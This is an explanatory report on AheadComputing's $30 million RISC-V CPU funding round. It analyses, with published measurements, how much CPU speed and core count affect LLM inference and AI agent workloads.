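# AheadComputing's $30 million round and its plan to build faster CPUs for AI workloads

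## The funding round and the company

AheadComputing is an American company that designs cores for CPUs, the general-purpose processors in computers. Four CPU architects who had left Intel founded it in Portland, Oregon, in July 2024. On January 21, 2026, it announced another $30 million in funding, for a total of $53 million. The money is for research and development, software, and a test chip, which engineers use to check a design and do not sell in volume. The company's first product was still in development at the time.

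Eclipse, Toyota Ventures and Cambium led the $30 million round together. Eclipse had also led the company's first round a year earlier, while Cambium and Toyota Ventures, the carmaker's investment arm, were not among the earlier backers. Corner, Trousdale Ventures, EPIQ, MESH and Stata also invested, according to the press release from AheadComputing (2026). Silicon Legal, the law firm that represented Toyota Ventures, gives the same amount and investors in *SLS Client Toyota Ventures Co-Leads AheadComputing's $30MM Seed2 Financing*. Both accounts come from parties to the deal or their lawyers.

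The company calls this a "Seed2" round, a second round of seed funding before it tries for a Series A. A startup's seed round usually pays for its first employees and early design work. Later rounds carry letters, beginning with Series A, where investors tend to want a product or paying customers. The "Seed2" label has no legal definition, and little can be inferred from it. Chip companies spend heavily for years before they have anything to sell, so a second seed round is less unusual for them than for software firms.

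### What AheadComputing designs

A CPU (central processing unit) runs a computer's operating system, its ordinary programs and the software that directs other chips. A GPU (graphics processing unit) does many simple calculations at once and handles most of the arithmetic inside AI models. AheadComputing argues that CPUs matter more as AI shifts toward agents, which are models that work in a loop and use ordinary software until a task is done.

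Each CPU contains several cores, and each core can run a program by itself. A laptop chip may have about ten cores, and a large server chip more than a hundred. Extra cores let a machine run more jobs at once, but they don't speed up a job that has to run as one sequence of steps. GeekWire's report on the round lists such work among the tasks that CPUs still handle. Only a faster core can finish it sooner, and AheadComputing is targeting this market. The company calls its goal per-core performance, meaning how fast one core finishes a given program.

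A processor's instruction set is the list of basic commands that software can give it, such as "add these two numbers" or "fetch this value from memory." A core's microarchitecture is the internal design that carries out those commands. Intel and AMD both sell processors with the x86 instruction set, so the same copy of Windows runs on either, but their cores differ greatly in internal design and speed. AheadComputing has chosen RISC-V, an open instruction set that anyone can implement without paying for a license. The company claims the microarchitecture as its own invention but has published little about it.

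AheadComputing, which calls itself "an IP design house," initially plans to license core IP (intellectual property) rather than sell chips. Core IP is a finished core design that other companies license and build into their own chips. The best-known business of this kind is Arm, the British company whose designs are in nearly every smartphone. TechRadar's *Startup formed by former Intel engineers and backed by AMD legendary chip* made that comparison when AheadComputing's first round closed. Licensing spares AheadComputing the cost of making and selling chips in volume, but its cores will reach the market only if another company builds chips around them.

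Eclipse, the lead investor, describes core IP as the first step in a plan that continues with chiplets, small pieces of silicon that a manufacturer joins with others in one package. The sources differ somewhat on which markets come first. The January press release puts data centers first and mentions "customer design exploration" with unnamed hyperscalers, the operators of the largest data centers. An undated profile on Eclipse's site, *Debbie Marr, Jonathan Pearce, Srikanth Srinivasan, and Mark Dechene*, says the company will start with workstations and edge computing (machines that process data close to where it arises) and move to cloud and mobile later. Workstations would be the easier place to start, since a buyer there wants one fast machine and risks less than a cloud operator with a whole fleet to convert. AheadComputing has not said publicly which order is current.

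The AI part of the pitch has also changed. In early 2025 the company talked about "everyday" AI applications with little parallelism, such as help with programming, according to Clarke's *Out-of-Intel startup AheadComputing raises US$21.5 million*. Reuters' *Ex-Intel executives raise $21.5 million for RISC-V chip startup* (2025) listed shortages of bandwidth, the rate at which data can move, among the problems the company meant to solve. AI agents became the main focus only in the January 2026 announcement. The core design need not have changed, because a fast general-purpose core suits many kinds of software, and a startup will naturally stress whichever kind investors currently care about.

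### The two rounds and the missing $1.5 million

On February 19, 2025, AheadComputing (2025) announced its first round, $21.5 million in seed funding led by Eclipse, with participation from Maverick Capital, Fundomo, EPIQ Capital Group and the chip designer Jim Keller. That round and the $30 million round of January 2026 add up to $51.5 million, but the company announced a total of $53 million. It has not publicly explained the $1.5 million difference, though a regulatory filing provides a likely explanation.

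American companies that sell securities without registering them for public sale must notify the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, on Form D. The notice is due within 15 days after the first sale, according to the SEC's *Filing a Form D Notice* (2024). In an amended notice of October 24, 2025, AheadComputing (2025) reported that it had sold all of a $53,089,962 offering to 20 investors. Of this, $22 million was in SAFEs (simple agreements for future equity), whose buyers pay at once and get shares later, usually when the company next sells stock at a set price. The remaining amount, about $31.1 million, must be the preferred stock that the company also listed, as Series Seed-1 and Series Seed-2.

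| | Press announcements | SEC filing, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| First round | $21.5 million | $22.0 million (SAFEs) |
| Second round | $30 million | about $31.1 million (preferred stock) |
| Sum | $51.5 million | about $53.1 million |
| Total the company announced | $53 million | |

On this reading, the gap consists of about $500,000 more in SAFEs than the first announcement mentioned and about $1.1 million more in stock than the second. Late or small investors could easily account for both differences. The two announcements together name 11 investors, but the filing reports 20.

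Matching the SAFEs to the February 2025 round is an inference, and the date of the first sale doesn't fit it well. AheadComputing gave that date as April 23, 2025, two months after it told the press that it had secured the seed money. Under SEC rules, a sale happens when the first investor is irrevocably committed, so the company may have announced the round before completing the paperwork. It seems less likely that the February money was separate, because the company would then have raised nearly $75 million by October 2025, yet it announced a total of only $53 million three months later.

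The filing also shows that investors had committed the entire sum by late October, at least three months before AheadComputing announced it in January. The company had probably spent some of the money on salaries by then, which affects any estimate of how long the funds will last.

No one has disclosed a valuation. One must exist, because selling preferred stock requires a price per share, but neither the press release nor Toyota Ventures' law firm gives it, and Form D has no field for it. AheadComputing also declined to state its revenue on the form. Outsiders therefore can't tell what share of the company the $30 million bought, or whether the company's price rose between the two rounds. A steep rise would have suggested that investors with access to the technical details liked what they found. Without that information, the best evidence of their opinion is that Eclipse and EPIQ invested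 again after watching the company for a year.

### The founders and the team

All four founders came from Intel's Advanced Architecture Development Group, a CPU design team in Oregon. Clarke, in *Intel CPU architects leave to form RISC-V startup*, lists their posts:

- Debbie Marr, now chief executive, was the group's chief architect and an Intel Fellow, one of the company's highest technical ranks.
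- Jonathan Pearce was a principal engineer and CPU architect, with 22 years at Intel.
- Srikanth Srinivasan led the teams for the front end of the core, which fetches and decodes instructions, and the back end, which executes them.
- Mark Dechene, a principal engineer with 16 years at Intel, led the architecture team for memory execution, the part of a core that reads and writes data.

Between them they had run the main parts of a modern CPU core, which is an unusually complete set for a startup.

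Marr has the longest record. She joined Intel in 1988 and worked on its first laptop CPU a year later, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jim Keller joins ex-Intel chip designers in RISC-V startup focused on breakthrough*. She was one of the architects of the Pentium Pro, Intel's first server processor, and of several generations of the Pentium 4. She developed Hyper-Threading, which lets one core work on two streams of instructions at once, during the Pentium 4 years. Later she was chief CPU architect for Haswell and Ice Lake, two of Intel's main processor designs of the 2010s, and in 2019 she became chief architect of the advanced group. She told SiliconANGLE's *AheadComputing lands $30M to build RISC-V processors for AI data centers* (2026) that she had been "the multiprocessor architect that got Intel into the server market."

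The startup put up its website shortly before Intel announced that it would cut about 15,000 jobs, or 15 percent of its workforce. The layoffs probably made hiring easier. TechSpot reported that AheadComputing grew from four people to forty in five months. In February 2025, Rogoway looked through the staff's social networking profiles for *Intel alumni raise $21.5 million for Portland computing startup* and found that the vast majority had worked at Intel. By January 2026 the company employed nearly 120 people, three times as many as eleven months earlier. Its listed locations include Beaverton and Hillsboro, two suburbs west of Portland.

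AheadComputing credits this team with more than 1,000 years of combined experience in CPU design and more than 70 shipped products. The experience averages a little over eight years for each of the 120 people, which is respectable for a group that must include some junior engineers. The product count covers whole careers, so it reflects work at earlier employers. At Intel, the architects also had the company's own factories, far larger teams to test each design, and an instruction set with decades of software behind it, all of which a startup lacks. The founders' record is good evidence that they can design a competitive core, but weaker evidence that a company of this size can finish one, prove that it works and persuade others to build it into their chips.

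### Jim Keller and Tenstorrent

Keller is the best-known outsider in the company. He developed processors at Apple, AMD, Tesla and Intel, where he worked while Marr was in the advanced group. In February 2025, he invested in the first seed round and joined the board. "Open RISC-V is where you can innovate. Unconstrained," he wrote in his announcement. In its October 2025 filing, the company listed three directors: Marr, Keller and Greg Reichow, a partner at Eclipse. Toyota Ventures and Cambium had no one on the board then.

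Keller is also chief executive of Tenstorrent, which makes AI processors and designs its own RISC-V CPU cores. Tenstorrent sells complete AI servers and licenses its designs, including CPU technology, to companies that want to build their own chips, according to Move the Needle's *Tenstorrent raises $1.5bn to scale its alternative to Nvidia's AI computing* (2026). AheadComputing plans to make money from the same kind of license. Yet it lists Tenstorrent as one of four partners helping with its first product, along with Alchip, Cadence and Skyechip, and has not described what Tenstorrent contributes.

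Keller sits on AheadComputing's board, has his own money in it, and runs a firm that is both its partner and a possible rival for customers. The arrangement can benefit both companies, because RISC-V still lacks much of the software available for x86 and Arm, and each gains if the other helps fill the gap. Keller has presented it as a joint effort to build up the RISC-V ecosystem. The firms' interests would conflict if both offered a fast core to the same buyer, and neither has said publicly how it would handle that.

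Keller's several roles also affect how much weight his praise deserves. In the January press release, he credited the team with the caliber of engineering that "delivers generational leaps, not evolutionary steps." He is well placed to judge a CPU design and may well have seen this one in detail, but he also profits if others believe him. The other endorsers in the release also stand to profit, since Eclipse, Corner and MESH are investors and Alchip is a partner. None of them is a customer, and no one offers a measurement.

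Tenstorrent has since raised far more money than AheadComputing. Wheatley (2026), in *Chip legend Jim Keller's Tenstorrent raises $1.5B to expand its open compute*, reported its new $1.5 billion round on October 19, 2026. The round valued Tenstorrent at $6.2 billion and included Eclipse as an investor, according to Rojas (2026), in *Tenstorrent raises $1.5 billion to challenge Nvidia on AI chips*. AheadComputing's lead backer thus has a stake in both firms, and the round was about 28 times everything AheadComputing has raised. No further financing, sale or merger involving AheadComputing had come to light by early December 2026. An undated listing on Eclipse's job board, *AheadComputing*, gives the company's stage as "Seed."

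## What the CPU does in AI workloads

AheadComputing's plan assumes that CPUs slow down AI systems often enough for customers to want faster ones. In the servers that run AI models, CPUs prepare each request and send the GPUs their next instructions. When a model works as an agent, CPUs also run the ordinary software the agent uses, such as a search engine or a program's tests. Two research teams with members at Georgia Tech have measured this work in detail, and both found long delays. Much of the delay came from having too few cores or from waiting for memory, disks and networks, so faster cores would only partly reduce it.

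### One request's path through a server

When someone sends a chatbot a long document and a question, the text arrives at a server with several GPUs and one or two CPUs. The model works with numbers, so the CPU first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with its own number. One common method, byte pair encoding, starts with single characters and joins neighboring pairs from a fixed list until no listed pairs remain. For example, it joins "t" and "h" into "th," then "th" and "e" into "the." The work grows in proportion to the length of the text, and the GPUs can't start on the request until the CPU has finished tokenizing it.

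The CPU then schedules the request. GPUs work most efficiently on many requests at once, so before each step a program on the CPU decides which requests go into the next batch and where to store their data in GPU memory. The CPU also handles the web connections over which requests arrive. *Characterizing CPU-Induced Slowdowns in Multi-GPU LLM Inference* (Chung, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes this as much lighter work than tokenization.

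The GPUs do the model's arithmetic in two phases, as the Georgia Tech Systems for AI Lab (2026) explains in an introduction to agent workloads. During prefill, they process all the input tokens and save intermediate results for each one. During decode, they generate the answer one token at a time, reusing the saved results. The user's wait for the answer to begin, called the time to first token, includes tokenization, any time in a queue and the prefill.

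The CPU stays involved while the GPUs compute. A GPU runs kernels, small programs that each do one operation, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. The CPU launches each kernel, normally within microseconds, and a pass through a large model can take hundreds of launches. NVIDIA's CUDA Graphs shortens this work by letting the CPU record a series of launches once and replay it with a single command. But the recording can't include decisions that depend on the latest output. After each token, software on the CPU has to check whether the answer is complete or the model has output a tool call, and then choose the next batch.

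Finally, the CPU turns the output tokens back into text and sends them to the user. It may have very little time for all this. *How to control number of CPUs used for GPU inference?*, a user's post on the forum of the open-source serving program vLLM, mentions GPU steps as short as 5 milliseconds for an 8-billion-parameter model on NVIDIA's H100. At that pace, the GPU needs new instructions 200 times a second. If the CPU added one millisecond between steps, the GPU would be idle a sixth of the time. Serving programs try to prepare the next step while the GPU is still working on the current one, and larger models give the CPU more time to do so.

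### How one late launch holds up a group of GPUs

The largest models need several GPUs, which usually split the work of each layer. Each GPU computes its part and then exchanges results with the others, and none can continue until all have finished. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, has 80 layers, so this exchange happens many times for every token.

Each GPU has its own process on the CPU that launches its kernels. If the CPU has too few free cores, one of these processes has to wait, and its GPU starts late. Chung and colleagues give an example in which a one-millisecond delay on a single core makes all eight GPUs lose a millisecond. On Amazon's cloud, a delay on a core that rents for a few cents an hour therefore idles a machine that rents for about $55 an hour.

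The team confirmed the effect by timing individual GPU operations on a four-GPU server under heavy load. When they cut the number of CPU cores from 32 to 6, calculation times stayed within 1 percent, but exchanges between GPUs took 3.47 times as long on average. At the 99th percentile, one GPU spent 1.3 seconds in an exchange, while the three waiting for it spent 5.1 to 6.2 seconds. NVIDIA's standard monitoring tool counts a GPU as busy during such a wait, so an operator could see nearly full use and order more GPUs when the server lacks CPU cores.

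A similar delay occurs on the CPU itself. At each step, vLLM's scheduler posts instructions in memory that all the GPU processes share, and it can't post the next set until every process has read the last one. The scheduler and the GPU processes check this memory continuously instead of sleeping, which uses CPU time that the slowest process needs. Under load, the CPU's average work time per step rose from 2–16 milliseconds to 46–73 milliseconds, and the 99th percentile was 0.5–1.7 seconds.

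Adding cores roughly halved the worst delays, but the average stayed high. Chung and colleagues found the same design in SGLang and TensorRT-LLM, two other serving programs, and attribute the delay to that design. Extra cores help least with this delay. A faster core might help more, but the team didn't test one.

### Why long agent sessions raise the CPU's share

An agent sends the model many requests during one task, and each request contains the whole conversation so far. The GPU can skip most of the repeated text because it still holds the results from the previous turn, but the tokenizer usually starts again from the first word.

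When a tool call adds 2,000 tokens to a 100,000-token session, the CPU tokenizes all 102,000, while the GPU computes only the new 2,000 because it reuses cached work from earlier turns. The more cached work the GPU can reuse, the larger the CPU's share of the wait.

SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, has collected recordings of people's work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to test servers. They contain 135,282 requests from 393 sessions, an average of 344 each. The firm left out sessions with fewer than 20 requests, so ordinary sessions are probably shorter. If one conversation grew steadily to 200,000 tokens over 344 requests, the CPU would tokenize about 34 million tokens in all, about 170 times the length of the final text.

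Chung and colleagues estimate that a prompt of a million tokens would take several seconds of CPU time at current speeds. A server could avoid much of this work by keeping the tokens from earlier turns, just as it keeps the GPU's results. Better software could therefore reduce this part of the CPU's load before any new processor reaches the market.

### What more cores achieved

Chung and colleagues tested three kinds of server, with NVIDIA H100, H200 or RTX Pro 6000 GPUs. Each server had eight GPUs and 64 Intel Xeon cores, and the team limited how many of each a job could use. On the H200 machines, they compared tokenization time with prefill time. They ran Llama 3.1 70B on eight GPUs with 32 cores, and Qwen3 30B, an open model from Alibaba, on four GPUs with 16 cores.

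Tokenization accounted for up to about 80 percent of the time to first token, with the maximum occurring for long inputs in large batches. This excludes generating the rest of the answer, which can take much longer. The researchers timed tokenization separately from the rest of the work before the first token, so the figure is not a measurement from a live server.

They then sent a live server a steady stream of requests, the longest with 114,000 tokens, and measured how long a separate short request of about 2,800 tokens had to wait. Llama 3.1 8B ran on the RTX Pro 6000 machine, and Qwen3 30B and Llama 3.1 70B ran on the H100 machine. The server had 5, 8, 16 or 32 CPU cores when using four GPUs, and 9, 16, 32 or 64 when using eight.

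Going from the fewest CPU cores to plenty cut the time to first token by a factor of 1.47 to 7.11, without any extra GPUs. (The upper figure was 5.15 in an earlier revision of the paper.) Some servers with too few cores never answered within the 200-second limit. In those cases, slow handling kept requests in the system longer, new ones piled up behind them, and the growing queue slowed the CPU further. With Llama 3.1 8B on four GPUs, five cores stayed near full load for up to 100 seconds, while the peaks passed within seconds with eight or more cores.

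The largest gains are measured against a deliberately poor setup. To serve a model, vLLM runs at least two more processes than there are GPUs, so with the smallest allocation some had to share a core. With one more core, every process had its own, but the wait was still 2.63 times as long on average as with plentiful cores. The tokenizer's many parallel threads still competed with everything else.

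Mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each token, were affected more. Qwen3 30B activates about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters at a time, so its GPU steps are short and the CPU's work takes up a larger share of each step. The server was overloaded at two to four requests per second with Qwen3 30B, but could handle eight to 16 with the much larger Llama 3.1 70B. Many recent large models use a mixture-of-experts design, so the result is more relevant than the age of the Llama models suggests.

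Chung and colleagues came closest to testing whether faster cores could replace extra ones when they swapped in fastokens, a faster tokenizer. With the fewest cores, Llama 3.1 70B could then handle 16 requests per second, a rate at which it had timed out before. The wait was still 2.13 times as long as with plentiful cores, and the model timed out again at 28 requests per second. The comparison is imperfect because a faster core would also speed up scheduling and kernel launches. Still, the result suggests that faster tokenization alone only lets a server with too few cores take more load before it fails.

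More cores are also cheap. By the paper's figures, 16 additional virtual cores at 5 cents an hour each would add 80 cents to the hourly price of Amazon's eight-GPU H100 machine, or about 1.5 percent. A customer whose GPUs wait for the CPU can buy more existing cores without changing instruction sets or suppliers. AheadComputing therefore needs customers who have already added cores and whose GPUs still wait for work that can't run in parallel.

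The researchers examined 4.65 million job records from 2024 on two university clusters to see how often users run short of CPU cores. One cluster serves students, who choose their own allocations and get one core per task by default. Some requested a single core for four or eight H100 GPUs. The other serves researchers and gives each GPU its proportional share of the machine's cores, yet many of its jobs had fewer than eight cores per GPU. In the team's tests, serving models with fewer than four to eight cores per GPU risked measurable slowdowns.

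These records cover physics and chemistry simulations as well as AI, and students are not typical cloud customers. Chung and colleagues note that shortages are rare when a job takes up a whole server, as the largest AI services presumably do. Some vendors also supply far more CPU cores per GPU, such as the 72 in NVIDIA's GH200. The experiments used only Intel CPUs and NVIDIA GPUs, so other combinations could behave differently.

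*Count the Work Done. Not Just the Cores*, an article for Intel by Eibschitz Segal, gives lower figures from an analysis of 739 Claude Code conversations. CPU processing and waiting took less than 1 percent of total time for a single request and up to 15 percent with 32 requests at once. Most of the increase came from scheduling and queues. Eibschitz Segal concludes that a faster core can't eliminate a queue. That is true, but a faster core does shorten the queue by finishing each job sooner. Intel sells processors with many cores as well as fast ones and has reason to stress the whole system over the speed of each core.

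Engineers could also make GPUs less dependent on the CPU. Chung and colleagues mention designs in which a GPU program runs continuously and fetches its own work, or in which GPUs communicate without the CPU. These designs require extensive changes to the serving software. NVIDIA's GPUs already contain a small RISC-V control processor that might take over some of the CPU's duties. RISC-V could therefore gain a larger role in AI servers without benefiting AheadComputing.

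### An agent's tool calls

Agents also need CPUs to run their tools, and the company now emphasizes this use most. Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to repair a function that fails its tests. The agent's controller, an ordinary program on a CPU, sends the model the request and a list of available tools. The model returns a tool call, a short piece of structured text that gives the name of a tool, such as one for opening files, and its inputs. The controller then runs the call, often in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage from mistakes.

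The controller then adds the file's contents to the conversation and sends everything back to the model. The server tokenizes the conversation again, the GPUs process the new part, and the model makes its next tool call, to edit the file or run the tests. If a test fails, the controller sends the error message back to the model in the same way. The loop ends when the model gives a final answer instead of another tool call.

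Network World's *Agentic AI could force a rethink of enterprise AI server design* describes a study of records from Microsoft's Azure cloud. The researchers found that agents spend far more time coordinating models, tools and control software than the designers of conventional AI servers assumed.

The tools don't have to run on the CPU that manages the GPUs. A coding agent may run its tests on the programmer's laptop or on a rented server in another building, and an online calculator runs on its owner's computers. Chip designers can therefore target two products, the host CPU inside a GPU server and the CPU in a separate server for tools. A shortage of host cores, such as the one Chung and colleagues studied, is weak evidence about demand for separate tool servers.

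An agent does not use the GPU while a tool runs. If the GPU serves only that agent, it sits idle, which fits Eibschitz Segal's argument that the GPU waits whenever the agent does. Eibschitz Segal also cites an estimate that GPUs do useful work only 50 to 60 percent of the time when agents run code. A shared server can process other users' requests in the meantime, although the paused agent's saved results still take up GPU memory. The amount of GPU time wasted therefore depends on how much other work is available.

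The person using the agent still has to wait for every step, because each one needs the result of the one before. NVIDIA makes this argument for Vera, its own server CPU, saying that the main sequence of steps determines how long a session takes, even if the agent sometimes starts several tools at once. AheadComputing's case is similar, but NVIDIA already has a CPU to sell. The argument is sound for tools that keep a core busy, though its practical value depends on how much of a session those tools take up.

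### Five agents, from search to software

*A CPU-Centric Perspective on Agentic AI* (Raj, Wang and Krishna, 2025) contains the fullest public measurements of CPU use in AI workloads. Raj and Krishna are at Georgia Tech and Wang is at Intel, where Raj did the work as an intern. Intel benefits if CPUs are seen as important, but the team published its code and included agents that barely use the CPU.

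The paper exists in two versions with different experiments. The researchers used a 48-core Intel CPU and an NVIDIA B200 GPU for the first version. They used two main systems for the revised version, a 64-core machine with an RTX Pro 6000 GPU and one that joins NVIDIA's 72-core Grace CPU to an H200 GPU. Both versions cover the same five kinds of agent.

| Agent and task | Tool | Tool time, first version | CPU's share of energy, revised version |
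|---|---|---|---|
| Haystack: answers from stored documents | Search of a large text collection | 6.0–8.0 s, or 84.5–90.6% of the total | 61% |
| SWE-Agent: programming | Running Bash and Python code | 43.8–78.7% of the total | 10–33% |
| LangChain: answers from the web | Web search and summaries | Up to 4.2 s for search, up to 3.5 s for summaries | 42–57% |
| ChemCrow: chemistry research | Search of scientific papers | 4.0–10.1 s, in totals of 12.6–18.8 s | 35–60% |
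| Toolformer: math problems | Online calculator | 1.4–1.7 s | 11–18% |

The energy column covers the Grace machine and counts only the energy the CPU and GPU used above idle. The ranges reflect different numbers of simultaneous tasks. SWE-Agent's figures differ most between the two columns. Its tools could take up most of the running time, yet with up to eight tasks at once the CPU used only 10 to 16 percent of the energy. A single program keeps one or a few cores busy and leaves the rest of a large CPU idle, so a long wait for the CPU doesn't mean the whole chip is busy. For such work, a buyer might prefer a few fast cores to many slower ones.

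Toolformer is the clearest example of a workload in which the model takes most of the time. In the revised tests, the model took 88 percent of the time on the first system and 77 percent on the second, which has the better GPU. Even an infinitely fast CPU could have saved at most the remaining 12 to 23 percent, part of which went to the online calculator. In the first version of the tests, the calculator took longer than the model's opening pass of about one second. The calculator depends on someone else's servers, so its response time can change even if the agent and its CPU stay the same.

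The revised tests also show that a faster GPU raised the tools' share of the coding agent's time to as much as 65 percent. This share can rise even if the tools take as long as before. If the model and the tools each need ten seconds, the tools account for half the total. If the model then becomes twice as fast, they account for two thirds. This is probably the best evidence for AheadComputing's timing, because GPU makers regularly release faster chips, and with each new generation everything else takes up a larger share of the wait.

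Newer models could instead reduce the CPU's share of the time. A model that reasons at length before each call spends more time on the GPU, and a more capable one may need fewer calls to finish a task. The models in these tests were small or old by the standards of late 2026. Toolformer uses GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model from 2021, and the first version's ChemCrow tests used a 2023 release of GPT-4. The shares are a guide to how each kind of agent behaves, but a poor basis for predicting how much a current product would gain from a faster CPU.

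Raj and colleagues also ran many tasks at once. The CPU in the first version could run 96 threads at a time, two on each of its 48 cores. When the researchers went from 64 to 128 simultaneous web-search agents, the average time to write a summary rose from 2.9 to 6.3 seconds because the programs had to take turns on the cores. The model's time also rose, from 2.6 to 3.9 seconds, as its saved results filled the GPU's memory.

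Without any new hardware, scheduling the 128 tasks as two groups of 64 cut the median time for the web agent from 11.21 to 5.32 seconds and used a quarter fewer CPU threads. Much of the drop in the median comes from half the tasks finishing early, while the last ones finish about when they did before. An operator can make such a change in an afternoon, so any new processor has to show an advantage over servers that already run this way.

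### The 90.6 percent figure

In the abstract of the first version of their paper, Raj and colleagues wrote that tool processing on CPUs can take up to 90.6 percent of total time. In Fierce Network's *Akamai warns of an agentic AI 'latency crisis'*, Alexander of Akamai, a cloud company that offers CPU capacity near its customers, presents this number as the CPU's share of the delay in agentic workloads. Chung and colleagues also cite it, in a paper they revised after the original figure had changed.

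It describes one agent, Haystack, at its most extreme. Haystack answers questions from stored documents. For each question, it compared the query with every entry in a 305-gigabyte collection of web text, which took six to eight seconds. The model then needed half a second or less to write an answer. Many commercial search systems use approximate methods that check only a small part of a collection. Raj and colleagues chose exhaustive search because an earlier study had found that it gave more accurate answers.

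The maximum fell from 90.6 percent in the revised version because the team ran a new experiment with different machines and a changed collection, which now held 115 gigabytes. The introduction gives a figure of up to 88 percent, while the detailed results give up to 89 percent for document search. The difference may be due to rounding.

If the smaller collection had shortened the search time in proportion and nothing else had changed, the share would have fallen to about 78 percent, so other differences between the two setups must have offset most of the reduction. The two maximums are close, but they come from different tests, and neither is an average for agents in general.

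Akamai also uses the number as if time spent on a tool were time the CPU spent computing. The researchers measured how long each tool took from start to finish, and a core may spend some of that time waiting for data.

### What the tools wait for

The document search depends heavily on memory and storage. The document collection is far too large for the cache, the small, fast memory inside a CPU, so the cores must fetch most of it from elsewhere. When Raj and colleagues ran more than 32 searches at once, competition for the cache and the disk limited performance. A faster core would finish processing the available data sooner and then wait for more.

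Toolformer's calculator and the web agent's page downloads depend on the network. The local CPU sends a short request and has almost nothing to do until the reply arrives. Raj and colleagues could run many of these calls at once with almost no slowdown, which would have been impossible if each had needed its own core. ChemCrow's literature search uses both the network and the local CPU, because the agent downloads scientific papers and then reads through them. Akamai proposes moving such work closer to the data and the user, which would shorten the distance messages travel and could help even with ordinary cores.

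Summarizing text and running code depend more on computation. The web agent uses LexRank, which scores sentences by their similarity to one another. It needs so much processor time that it slowed sharply once all the cores were in use. SWE-Agent's Bash and Python commands are harder to classify. Compiling a program or running tests can keep a core busy for minutes, but the same command may also read thousands of small files or download a software package before it starts to compute.

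## How much a faster core would speed up AI work

A faster core shortens only the time a core spends computing, and much of an agent's time goes to the model, disks and networks. *CPU Micro-Architectural Characteristic Sensitivity Study on CPU-Side Agentic Task Latency* (Adiletta, Ji and colleagues, Brown University, 2026) contains data from the closest test so far, in which researchers more than doubled a desktop CPU's clock speed. The CPU's part of a typical coding task then ran 1.17 times as fast with one agent and 1.34 times as fast with eight. Based on those figures, a core 1.5 times as fast would shorten the CPU's part by roughly 9 to 16 percent, and the whole task by less. Where many agents share a machine, more cores and better scheduling have brought much larger gains, though neither helps a single agent much.

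### The iron law and Amdahl's law

Computer architects split a program's running time into three factors, in a formula known as the iron law of processor performance:

time = instructions × cycles per instruction × seconds per cycle

"Instructions" is the number of basic commands the core carries out to finish the program. It depends on the program, the instruction set, and the compiler that translates the source code. "Cycles per instruction" is the average number of clock ticks each instruction takes. Architects usually quote its inverse, instructions per cycle (IPC). "Seconds per cycle" is the length of one tick, the inverse of the clock speed. At 4 GHz, or 4 billion ticks a second, a tick lasts 0.25 nanoseconds.

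A program with 10 billion instructions takes 1.25 seconds on a 4 GHz core that completes two instructions per clock cycle (an IPC of two). If a better design raises the IPC to three, the time falls to 0.83 seconds. A 6 GHz clock would give the same time with an IPC of two, but very few CPUs reach that speed. AheadComputing's founders specialize in microarchitecture, which mainly affects IPC.

Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the effect on a larger task when only part of it gets faster:

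speedup = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Here f is the share of the original time that the improvement affects, and s is how many times faster that share becomes. The speedup is the old total time divided by the new one. If a task spends half its time on a core that becomes 1.5 times as fast, the speedup is 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/1.5), or 1.2. Even an infinitely fast core could only double the speed, because the other half would take as long as before.

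For agents, f is hard to measure. Using the time an agent's tools take gives too high an estimate, because tools also wait for data. A more direct method is to change only the speed of the cores and time the same tasks again.

### The Brown University experiment

Adiletta and colleagues used an Intel Core i9-14900KS, a desktop chip with eight fast cores and sixteen slower ones, and ran the agents only on the fast cores. The tasks came from Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on jobs they do by typing commands. The team first recorded an open model, Qwen3-Coder 30B, working on 47 tasks and kept the 39 that finished without a model error.

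The team then replayed the recorded answers, so the agent made the same tool calls in every run. Each answer arrived after an artificial delay based on the speed of a similar model on NVIDIA's B200 GPU, and the team subtracted these delays from the total time. The remaining CPU-side time covers tokenization, the agent's control program and the tools, including any waits for disks or networks.

In eight experiments, the team varied the core clock, the number of cores, and the speeds of the main memory and the "uncore," the part of the chip that holds the shared cache and connects the cores to memory. The table shows speedups calculated from the paper's run times with Hyper-Threading off, so each core ran one stream of instructions.

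| Change | One agent, median | One agent, mean | Eight agents, median | Eight agents, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core clock, 2.5 to 5.5 GHz | 1.17 | 1.21 | 1.34 | 1.19 |
| Core clock, 4.5 to 5.5 GHz | 1.04 | 1.04 | 1.03 | 1.02 |
| Uncore clock, 1 to 4 GHz | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.10 | 1.05 |
| Cores per agent, 1 to 8 | 1.04 | 1.05 | not tested | not tested |
| Memory, 2,400 to 4,800 million transfers per second | 0.99 | 1.01 | not tested | not tested |

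For one agent, core clock had by far the largest effect. Halving memory speed barely mattered, although it added about 25 nanoseconds to each access.

The paper gives the first figure in the table as 1.154. The team seems to have divided the median at 2.5 GHz without Hyper-Threading, 12.05 seconds, by the median at 5.5 GHz with it, 10.44 seconds. The 5.5 GHz median without Hyper-Threading is 10.28 seconds, which gives 1.17. The paper's figure of 1.341 for eight agents compares times with the same Hyper-Threading setting.

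Adiletta and colleagues conclude that several agents running at once benefit more from core speed than one agent does, but this holds for the median task time and not for the mean. The median of 39 tasks is the time of the twentieth-longest, so changes in a few mid-length tasks can move it considerably. The mean gives more weight to long tasks, and it improved slightly more with one agent than it did with eight. The mean is probably the better measure for an operator who cares about the total work a machine completes.

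### What a core 1.5 times as fast would save

Amdahl's law can also run backward, from a measured speedup to the share of time that depends on core speed:

f = (1 − 1/speedup) / (1 − 1/s)

The clock rose from 2.5 to 5.5 GHz, so s is 2.2. With one agent, the speedup of 1.17 gives an f of about 0.27, meaning about a quarter of the CPU-side time scaled with core speed. With eight agents, the speedup of 1.34 gives an f of about 0.47, or just under half.

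A core 1.5 times as fast removes a third of the time that scales with core speed. This saves about 9 percent of CPU-side time for one agent and 16 percent for eight. Calculated from mean times, the saving is about 10 percent in both cases.

These savings are relative to a 2.5 GHz core and would be smaller if the existing core were faster. Based on median times, only 22 percent of CPU-side time scaled with core speed between 4.5 and 5.5 GHz for one agent, and 15 percent for eight. A core 1.5 times as fast would then save 7 percent of CPU-side time for one agent and 5 percent for eight. For eight agents, the mean time changed too little over this range to distinguish from chance. Intel's server chips with a closely related core reach at most about 4 GHz, so a server buyer would start between the 2.5 and 4.5 GHz cases.

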